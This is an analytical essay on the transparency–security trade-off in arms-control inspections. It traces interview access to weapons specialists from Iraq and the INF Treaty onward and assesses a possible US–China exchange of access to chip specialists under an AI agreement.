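Their model has two states. The monitoring state wants to stop the arming state from acquiring a new weapon. In each round it either takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up, or makes a peaceful offer. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and can then arm in secret. Opening up makes secret arming more likely to be detected. But it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, because inspectors learn more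 than whether the arming state is building the weapon.

A deal has to meet two conditions. What Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement can be written as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the probability of detecting secret arming, λ is the chance that such arming succeeds within one round, and k is its cost. G is what the arming state gains from success compared with being caught and punished. S is the surplus the deal creates for the two sides together, and δ is the weight they give to the next round. The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it stands to gain by cheating. If a weapon is quick to build or would greatly change the balance of power, the deal requires a higher probability of detection (τ).

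The security requirement means that the arming state must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking it or arming against it than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is both enough to satisfy the monitoring state and safe for the arming state. If monitoring did not threaten the arming state's security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The basic model lets only one side arm, which fits Iraq better than the superpowers, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

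The model covers monitoring in general, but it has a fairly clear implication for interviews. The trade-off gets worse when a restricted activity shares its premises with other secrets, and interviews raise the same problem because a weapons engineer usually knows about permitted projects as well as banned ones, and about colleagues, budgets and weaknesses. For the INF Treaty, American designers developed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of the others, but nobody has an equivalent way to limit what a conversation reveals.

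Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. In Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so questioning its staff about the weapons would have exposed how he was protected while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern.

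Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could watch under construction, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

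U.S.-Soviet talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough to verify a freeze. Similar talks succeeded in 1972. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because its missiles could be moved at night, and the two sides agreed only after designing narrower inspections that both considered safe.

This is good evidence that the trade-off limits agreements among peers. The model also fits South Africa, which the leverage explanation does not easily explain. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs, so it had much less to lose by talking about them, and it still did not allow questions about its aircraft and missiles. Occupied Germany is an extreme case, since the Allies already controlled the country and could hardly gain a military advantage over it by asking questions.

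The model is weaker where researchers have to judge how severe the trade-off was. Between the two rounds of INF talks, Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous partly because they decided that their generals had been hiding incompetence, although Soviet missile factories were no less secret than before. Coe and Vaynman take such beliefs from memoirs and government records, which is better than inferring them from the outcome. But a historian who knows that a treaty succeeded may still more easily notice the officials who thought it safe. Coe and Vaynman also study only three arms races, although these are important cases that they say account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

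### Critics of the trade-off

Earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman replied that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. In their view, hawks' objections have some merit because the other country's government refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them.

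Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts the trade-off but uses Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to question whether anyone can set the required level of transparency on technical grounds. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate, rather than technical findings, and opponents of an agreement can always demand less doubt. If so, the minimum level of monitoring in the model changes with domestic politics, and Coe and Vaynman's reply covers only part of the problem.

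Daley also doubts that better technology will solve the problem, because software that can detect a violation can also be used to infer secrets from harmless-looking data, and the inspected state may respond by handing over less. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, expected improved sensors to make intrusive inspections less necessary, as satellites did. Daley's concern would also apply to interviews, since analysts could infer secrets by combining a few unremarkable transcripts with hiring records and publications.

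Some negotiations never reach the subject of inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes how officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have to worry that eagerness for a deal will look like willingness to make concessions elsewhere, for instance over Ukraine. The trade-off cannot explain the absence of interview rights where no one tried to negotiate a treaty.

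*Enemies in Agreement* (2026) challenges the model, which its author, Vaynman, helped develop. It argues that political upheaval inside a country makes agreements more likely because its rivals become less sure of what it will do. States that had trusted each other informally may hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected cheating may now think cooperation worth a try, but only with intensive monitoring. This fits the INF Treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev's new government signed with Ronald Reagan after scandal and a lost midterm election had weakened him. It also fits Russia's promises in 1992, months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

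Upheaval may therefore explain when rivals accept intrusive inspection, but not why inspectors could talk to staff under the 1992 statement and had to go through escorts under INF. The trade-off between intrusiveness and security still matters too, since Vaynman counts exposed vulnerabilities among the drawbacks of monitoring. In February 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues preparing for the next treaty that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness they wanted against its effect on their own security.

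### Suspicion, need and law

Suspicion explains the cases in the table fairly well. Apart from the Chemical Weapons Convention, every written promise or order that let inspectors question specialists concerned a state with a known or suspected weapons programme. Inspectors who have to reconstruct events from years ago, often after the papers have been burned, have good reason to want witnesses. Suspicion would also explain the Allies' modest demands in 1919.

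Suspicion alone does not produce access. For a decade it gained Western experts no access from the Soviet Union, and the 2015 deal contained no right to interview Iranian scientists, although the IAEA had been asking for years to interview one of them. Suspicion may explain why inspectors want interviews, but whether they get them has more to do with leverage.

The explanation that Cold War inspectors had less need of witnesses holds for the early treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that after years of Soviet objections to inspections on its territory, the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites and other national technical means. The Federation of American Scientists likewise says of New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, that the better these means are, the fewer and less intrusive the inspections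 need to be.

The absence of interviews from the INF Treaty is harder to explain by satellite monitoring, because satellites could not follow the treaty's missiles. The superpowers relied on inspectors, seals and sensors instead. The explanation fits the Biological Weapons Convention even less well. Satellites reveal almost nothing about biological weapons, so the need for witnesses is especially great, yet the convention has no inspectors.

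Negotiators also choose what to limit. American and Russian treaties mostly covered missiles and bombers instead of warheads, partly because nobody had a good way to check a warhead without revealing its design, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). So when a treaty seems not to need interviews, negotiators may have chosen to limit something inspectors could count because they did not want inspectors near anything more sensitive.

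Recent proposals for nuclear rivals go further in this direction. New START expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests replacing visits with "cooperative technical means". The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), proposes that states prove their compliance unilaterally, through open data and widely available monitoring tools, without a negotiated inspection system. This resembles what South Africa did, though it also made its engineers available.

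Research on verifying AI agreements more readily proposes access to people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and rates them as highly feasible within a year. That is surely right as far as logistics go, but the table suggests that the difficulty is getting rivals to agree to them.

Domestic law is the weakest explanation. It affected how the United States carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a private company's reluctance nearly stopped the Russian visits of 1994. But if legal rights were the main obstacle, the Soviet Union, where those rights were weaker, should have been readier than the United States to offer its specialists for questioning. Instead, the United States usually wanted more inspection than the Soviet Union did. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to American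 openness, which already let Soviet observers learn much without inspectors. American law also allows voluntary interviews, so it cannot explain why INF and START had none.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Two rivals are considering a treaty, and each thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the other will cheat. Undetected cheating would do the victim 100 units of harm. Interviews would raise inspectors' chance of detecting cheating from 0.5 to 0.7. They would therefore reduce each side's expected harm by 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 units.

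In an agreement between peers, each side would have to let the other question its specialists, and would expect to lose some secrets. A peer accepts only if it expects the interviews to be worth more to it than the secrets it would lose. A victor doesn't have to expose its own specialists, so it will demand interviews even if they are worth much less to it.

The answer changes if detection without interviews is much lower, say 0.1, and interviews still raise it to 0.7. They are then worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12, and a peer might accept three times the loss of secrets. But interviews must also raise detection by a large amount. If they raised it only from 0.1 to 0.3, they would again be worth 4. If satellites already caught 95 per cent of violations, even interviews that caught all the rest would be worth only 1.

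The other explanations can be represented by changing other numbers. If each side puts the chance of cheating at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the original interviews are worth 12, the same as if detection had been poor. If many witnesses have a legal right to stay silent and interviews therefore raise detection by only 0.1, their value falls to 2. A state that expects to lose 10 in secrets would refuse a reciprocal bargain worth 4, but would give in if refusing meant losing 50 to sanctions.

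The same arithmetic may explain why peers stop at escorted interviews. Suppose these raise the probability of detection by only 0.05, a benefit of 1, but the harm from lost secrets is just 0.5 because an official can interrupt. Private interviews have a benefit of 4 but a harm of 6. Two peers would accept escorted interviews and reject private ones, as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

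The example leaves out deterrence. If the prospect of interviews also halved the chance of cheating, the expected damage would fall from 10 to 3, and the interviews would be worth 7 instead of 4. The example also ignores what each side might gain by learning the other's secrets, which is one reason a host may distrust a rival that seems very keen on interviews.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition from a much fuller model, in which two countries pause the development of advanced AI. The pause can hold if monitoring strict enough to discourage cheating costs each country no more than it stands to gain. In Gan's numerical example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. But Gan counts only resources as a cost and leaves out the loss of secrets. That omission matters more for interviews than for most kinds of monitoring, because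 interviews cost little money but can give away important secrets.

### Causes that the cases cannot separate

Occupied Germany and Iraq in 2002 are the only cases in which access to specialists certainly extended to private interviews. Both states were coerced, both had run major weapons programmes, and in both cases the powers that wrote the rules exempted themselves. Explanations based on leverage, suspicion and reciprocity all predict this result. Because the two cases share all three features, they cannot show which factor mattered most.

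The causes also produce one another. Other states impose sanctions on a government caught with a hidden programme, so suspicion gives them leverage over it. That leverage allows powerful states to leave reciprocity out of the rules. Reciprocity and the trade-off are especially hard to tell apart, because a state that has to open its own laboratories objects mainly to what visitors might learn there.

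A few cases help to separate these explanations. South Africa suggests that leverage is not the only route to broad access, and Versailles shows that leverage and one-sided rules are not enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that reciprocity does not prevent interviews altogether. There is no case in which other states caught a powerful country, in no particular difficulty, with a secret programme and asked it for private interviews on equal terms. The Soviet Union in 1990 came closest, but the defector who exposed its germ weapons arrived just as the country was beginning to break up.

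The number of cases is also very small. Seven of the 16 rows in the table are clearly coerced. If private interviews had nothing to do with coercion and two rows got them at random, both rows would be coerced about one time in six. The evidence is weaker than even that calculation suggests, because it treats the rows as independent. Iraq appears twice and Iran three times, and the same five powers were behind most of the orders. Inspectors also carried lessons from one country to the next. Kelly writes in the VERTIC yearbook that the visits to Russia indirectly influenced UNSCOM's strategy in Iraq.

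Several entries are also judgment calls. A reader who thinks Libya and Russia were simply coerced would find more support for the leverage explanation than one who thinks both made a choice. A larger sample would help, and researchers could draw one from Vaynman's catalogue of about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, which includes some that winners imposed on losers. For each agreement, they could record whether inspectors were allowed to question staff and who else was in the room. They might still find too few private interviews to settle the question.

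## Whether the United States and China could exchange access to chip specialists

The United States and China would each have to give access to their own chip specialists to get access to the other's. Both already accept escorted interviews at chemical plants, but a chemical plant manager seldom knows much that the two governments are competing over. Chip specialists do, and in recent years both governments have restricted whom those specialists may work for and talk to.

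### How each government guards its specialists

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred "US persons" from helping certain Chinese plants develop or produce advanced chips without a licence. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents, even if they live in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. In October 2023 the department exempted people who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries. In December 2024 it changed its definition of an advanced memory chip, which changed which plants the rule covers.

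An older American export rule would cause more trouble for interviews, because it treats telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. If Elena, the imaginary chip engineer, worked in an American plant, she could tell a Chinese inspector where she worked and for how long, but she might need a licence to explain how she had tuned an etching machine. Answering without a required licence could be a crime unless the government exempted treaty inspections.

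China relies more on secrecy laws. Under the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, people whose jobs give them access to secrets need permission to travel abroad, and limits on their travel and employment continue for a time after they leave the job. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security even if they are not state secrets. It also lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they think the trip could endanger national security. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Treaty inspectors may not count as law enforcement, but an engineer who gave them data on that assumption would be taking a legal risk.

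Practice may be stricter than the law. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. For foreign inspectors to interview a specialist abroad, the Chinese government would have to arrange the kind of trip it discourages.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) is the best account of how China protects its chip specialists. It describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The prototype worked by early 2025 but had not yet made a usable chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

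One recruit from ASML received an identity card in a false name. At work, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and his employers told him to use their false names there. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the wider effort, keeps its chip teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing. Staff often sleep on site during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for this account, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions, but a second person confirmed the use of false identity cards.

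If the account is right, a personnel declaration could list only real employees and still be worthless, because the names might be aliases. The engineers' isolation would also limit what any one of them could tell an inspector. But the false names did not fool former colleagues, and the world learned of the laboratory because people talked. The wider effort involves thousands of engineers, which supports the view that a secret chip programme creates many witnesses, though it also shows that a government can keep most of them quiet for years.

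The project breaks no treaty, and China has every right to build a lithography machine. It hides the project largely because the United States is trying to stop the work. An honest declaration under a future agreement would expose activities that the agreement might allow, and it could also incriminate some of the recruits. Reuters reports that some are naturalised citizens of other countries, and any American among them might have broken the 2022 rule. South Africa dealt with a similar problem by ruling out inspectors' questions about its foreign suppliers.

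### Specialists outside both countries

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out many of the most important specialists, because they work in other countries. TSMC's most experienced engineers work mainly in Taiwan, and ASML's work mainly in the Netherlands. South Korean companies make most of the memory for AI chips, and Japan supplies many of the machines and materials.

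The Shenzhen laboratory recruited recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. Someone looking for a hidden lithography programme would therefore learn more from a list of former ASML employees than from any American list. But ASML is a Dutch company, and Reuters reports that European privacy laws limit its ability to track former employees. The Dutch government was planning to have research institutions screen staff who would have access to sensitive technology, but screening does not show where people go after they leave.

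Taiwan would be harder to include. Since 2022, people who pass its most important technologies to China have faced long prison sentences, so its engineers would need explicit protection before they spoke to inspectors. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would object to any text that treated it as a party. Taiwan belongs to neither the IAEA nor the United Nations, but the agency has checked its nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Chip inspectors might be able to use a similar arrangement, but Beijing tolerates the nuclear one partly because it does not want Taiwan to have a bomb, and it has no comparable reason to help Washington protect TSMC.

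### What the proposals offer

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements treat interviews as one of several overlapping checks. Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. Three use technology in or around AI chips, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The three that depend on people need the least preparation, while much of the technology for the others does not exist yet.

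Their most detailed plan for access to people concerns whistleblowers. A company would periodically send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not give an informant away. This is in effect a routine private interview, and it solves a problem the Iraqi scientists faced in 2003, when going alone to see the inspectors drew attention.

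The inspectors would keep to agreed questions, and employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for secrets. These reports would replace having a government official sit in on the interviews. They would probably restrain the inspectors quite well, but the government could also ask employees what they had told the inspectors.

Baker and colleagues also consider the possibility that a government sends impostors. Inspectors could check the visitors against publications and social media, test whether they know what someone in their job should know, and look at whether the number of people in each role is normal. An impostor could also reveal the deception. These checks would have helped in Iraq, where some interviewees had learned their answers in a briefing. Checking everyone would be hard, since TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees.

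Baker and colleagues briefly revisit *psychological inspection*, RAND's 1960 idea of using lie detectors. Reliable lie detection would make interviews much more useful, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. That seems wise, since governments could use the same technology to identify dissidents.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will be effective, and says they could be used to check chip production, among other things. But it assumes that governments have substantial political will to cooperate, and the experience of Iraq and Iran better fits the more doubtful view of Baker and colleagues.

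The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use interviews and whistleblowers mainly to enforce a ban on dangerous AI research. To find hidden chips, it would use whistleblowers, challenge inspections, intelligence, supply-chain records and data on electricity use. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and the treaty would support each country's own efforts to monitor the other. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

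Work published in late 2026 focuses more on the relationship between the two governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier cooperation between rivals and argue that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can work together. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a more popular account, includes a scenario that begins after a "warning shot", an event alarming enough to make both governments want a slowdown.

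Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but they left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on inspections. A crisis like this may produce a treaty quickly without making either side more willing to let foreigners question its scientists.

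### The talks of September and November 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. A few days before the first, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

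The presidents met in Washington in late September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's account of the results. Under the seventh item, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it refers to AI as "super intelligence".

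Neither passage mentions verification, inspectors or access to people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that the United States was much less enthusiastic.

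Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither a military agreement nor verification. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Satellites cannot show whether an officer really made a decision, so an outsider would probably have to ask the officer.

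Both governments say they want reciprocity. China promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in its list of September results, and Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" in November. Both statements were about relations in general and largely about trade, and agreeing to cut tariffs by equal amounts does not commit either government to equal access to laboratories.

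The incident channel could still help modestly. Washington and Beijing could use it to send each other written questions like those chemical inspectors may put to governments, such as why a chip plant has lost forty lithography engineers in six months. The government answering could lie, but it would have to commit to an explanation that later evidence might contradict.

### A possible reciprocal scheme

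Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit production of advanced chips and wanted to check that neither was building a secret plant. They might agree to give each other limited access to their chip specialists. The numbers below are invented.

The United States and China could each request 50 interviews a year with the other's chip specialists. Equal quotas would answer the objection about sovereignty, since each government would receive the same access it gave. They would also limit how many specialists the other side could study. But as in the exchange of visits to biological facilities with Russia, equal quotas don't account for differences in what each side needs to find out. A side that suspected three hidden chip plants would get no more interviews than one that suspected none.

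Inspectors would receive a list of roles before asking for anyone by name. It might show that a plant in Arizona or Shanghai employs 140 lithography engineers, including 20 with more than ten years' experience. Inspectors would choose a role, and the government would then name the people in it who were available for interview. For most specialists, this would meet the objections about safety and privacy. But without a full list of names, inspectors would find it much harder to notice that someone had disappeared.

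Cryptography could recover part of this loss. Each government would keep its list of names secret but give the inspectors a hash of every entry, a short string calculated from the entry that changes if the entry is altered. If inspectors chose entry 4,017, for example, the government would reveal it, and they would recalculate the hash to check that the government had not substituted a more reliable engineer. Each entry would need to include a long random number, because otherwise an intelligence agency could calculate hashes for every engineer it had heard of and look for matches.

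Hashes prevent a government from substituting names on its list, but not from leaving names out. To find omissions, inspectors could sometimes name a specialist themselves, perhaps from a patent, and require the government to reveal that person's entry. Even secretive programmes leave such traces. Reuters found that a Shanghai institute's team, led by a former ASML manager, had filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. These requests would have to count against the inspectors' quota, because otherwise inspectors could reconstruct the whole list one name at a time.

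An escort would attend the interviews to protect both trade secrets and Elena. Interviewers from countries without an advanced chip industry might further reassure both governments because they would have less use for what they heard, but they would also understand less of it. The inspectors who got most from talking to Iraqi and South African engineers knew a great deal about centrifuges and uranium enrichment.

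Having an official in the room makes an interview less likely to reveal anything. Suppose that 10,000 specialists are on the list, and that 6 per cent have noticed something relevant, such as a colleague leaving for an unknown employer. Half of these would reveal it in private, but only a tenth would in front of an official. The table gives the chance, in each case, that at least one of 50 interviews reveals something.

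| Whom inspectors question | Private interviews | Escorted interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random specialists, 6 per cent of whom know something | 78 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Lithography engineers, 20 per cent of whom know something | Over 99 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Random specialists, 0.6 per cent of whom know something | 14 per cent | 3 per cent |

With random selection, inspectors would need about 250 escorted interviews to do as well as with 50 private ones. Choosing people in the right roles helps a great deal, so even a list of roles without names would be valuable. But this calculation, like the one about Iraqi denials, overstates the value of interviews because it treats the witnesses as independent. Most people who leave without explanation will have innocent reasons, so a revealing answer would only help inspectors decide where to look next.

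Limiting inspectors to agreed questions would give companies more protection. Inspectors could ask Elena where she works, which machines she is responsible for, where former colleagues went and whether anyone has asked her to work at an undeclared site. They could not ask about settings, suppliers or the share of chips that work. But inspectors could not pursue an unexpected answer, and having to publish their questions in advance would make coaching easier.

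Baker and colleagues suggest a still narrower method, in which an employee privately reads what the company has declared about their work while representatives of both sides stand where they cannot see the screen. At a chip plant, Elena might say only whether the declaration is correct. That would reveal almost no technical knowledge, and her own government would not know exactly which statements she had seen. But if she said only that the declaration was incorrect, the inspector would have very little to investigate.

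Finally, specialists could be allowed to refuse to answer, with inspectors recording each refusal. This respects the American constitutional limits on compelled answers and is close to what the two countries already accept for chemical plants. But inspectors could not compel an answer that only one person knows. They could still learn something from the number of refusals. If one in ten honest engineers normally refuses, 50 requests would produce about five refusals, and 15 would be hard to explain by chance.

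That test would work badly for comparing the United States and China. Chinese specialists would probably almost never refuse to attend, because their government could tell them to, while some Americans would refuse on principle or on a lawyer's advice. The United States might therefore look less cooperative even if it had nothing to hide. Inspectors would have to compare each country's refusals with its own earlier record, which would take several years to build up.

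### If AI does more of the engineering

The scheme depends on a secret chip plant needing a large staff. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of staff who know about a violation, though they were thinking mainly of AI development, where the staff is already small. OpenAI's published credits for its 2023 model GPT-4 list 287 contributors, excluding staff at its partner Microsoft. If AI systems do most of the programming, a company might need to trust only a few dozen people.

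Chip production will probably keep more of the workers whom inspectors could interview. AI can help design a chip, plan a factory and analyse why a batch failed, but people still have to pour concrete, install machines weighing many tons and deliver chemicals. Inspectors might therefore learn more from a construction manager or a maintenance technician than from a famous designer. A definition of chip specialists limited to people with advanced degrees would exclude such workers.

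Automation could still badly damage the scheme. If the number of people who know something falls to a tenth, escorted interviews become almost useless, and even private ones would usually reveal nothing (last row of the table). The remaining specialists would also become more important to their government and more attractive to an assassin or a recruiter, so both sides would be more reluctant to name them.

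But AI could also make reciprocal access less risky. If AI systems come to know most of what an experienced engineer knows about making chips, interviews with engineers would reveal fewer secrets. This would help only if both countries had such systems. A country that was well ahead might worry less about what its engineers revealed and more about inspectors learning how it used AI.

Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this behaviour, but whoever did so would become another potential witness. Inspectors could hardly rely on this behaviour unless they could check which model a secret plant was using, which is difficult when they do not know where the plant is.

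### The American decision

The best argument for Washington to accept an exchange is that the United States would probably learn more than it revealed. American chip engineers often list their employer and speciality on professional networking sites, and American companies tell investors about new plants, so a list of roles would add fairly little to what China can already find out. China's chip programme is much more secretive, so a similar Chinese list would reveal more. The United States also has strong reasons to worry about hidden Chinese production, because years of export controls have encouraged China to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot see.

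American officials would worry more about the interviews. The United States and its allies still lead in the most advanced chip technology, so China would probably learn more from an equal number of interviews. An official monitoring the interview can stop an engineer from describing a process but may not notice when a casual remark reveals something important. An interviewer could also use a legitimate meeting to identify someone to try to recruit later. Dutch intelligence has warned that China recruits employees of Western high-tech companies, and Reuters found signing bonuses starting at $420,000.

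Many chip engineers in the United States were born in China, and some have parents there. A meeting with a Chinese inspector could frighten such an engineer even if the inspector made no threat. American employers might also become suspicious of anyone the inspectors often asked to see. Using interviewers from third countries and letting engineers refuse interviews would reduce this danger, but an engineer who refused might attract suspicion too.

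Companies would also object, as Pfizer did in 1994, and a chip company has even more to lose from someone who understands its manufacturing. The administration would have to persuade these companies and Congress while the president opposed global regulation of AI. Washington might accept a list of roles and a few tightly limited interviews, but probably only if it already badly wanted a chip agreement for other reasons.

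### The Chinese decision

China might mind the interviews less. Its government can choose which subjects staff may discuss, instruct them beforehand and question them afterwards. North Korea, which had similar control over its technicians, agreed to interviews in 2008 but resisted sampling. Escorted interviews would also let China ask about American plants, which interest it because most of the world's advanced AI chips go to American companies. Inspectors would treat the two countries as equals, and that status matters to China.

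The list would be harder for China to accept. Even without names, an honest count of lithography engineers by location would reveal where China's most secret chip projects were and roughly how advanced they had become. The United States could use that information to verify the agreement, but also to find the intermediaries who supply those projects with used machine parts. The trade-off between transparency and security is unusually direct here because the United States is already trying to stop the work that the list would expose. The killing of Iranian scientists would give China another reason to keep its leading specialists anonymous.

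The same rules would therefore cause different problems for the two countries. The United States could publish a list of roles with little risk but would find interviews risky, while China could manage the interviews but would find the list dangerous. Letting each country give what it minds least would not easily solve this, because the United States would receive coached interviews and China a list of largely public facts, and neither would learn much about a hidden plant.

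A larger bargain might make China more willing to grant access to its specialists. Baker and colleagues argue that if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, the United States would not need such broad export bans. China would then have less need for a secret supply chain and less to lose by describing it. But the United States would have to give up some of its lead for better information, and American officials would worry that China could take the chips and continue the secret work.

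The United States and China have so far not tried to negotiate an exchange of access to chip specialists. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries' disputes over AI chips remained unresolved after the November summit. China has little reason to tell American inspectors where its lithography engineers are while American export controls are in place and it is working to escape them.
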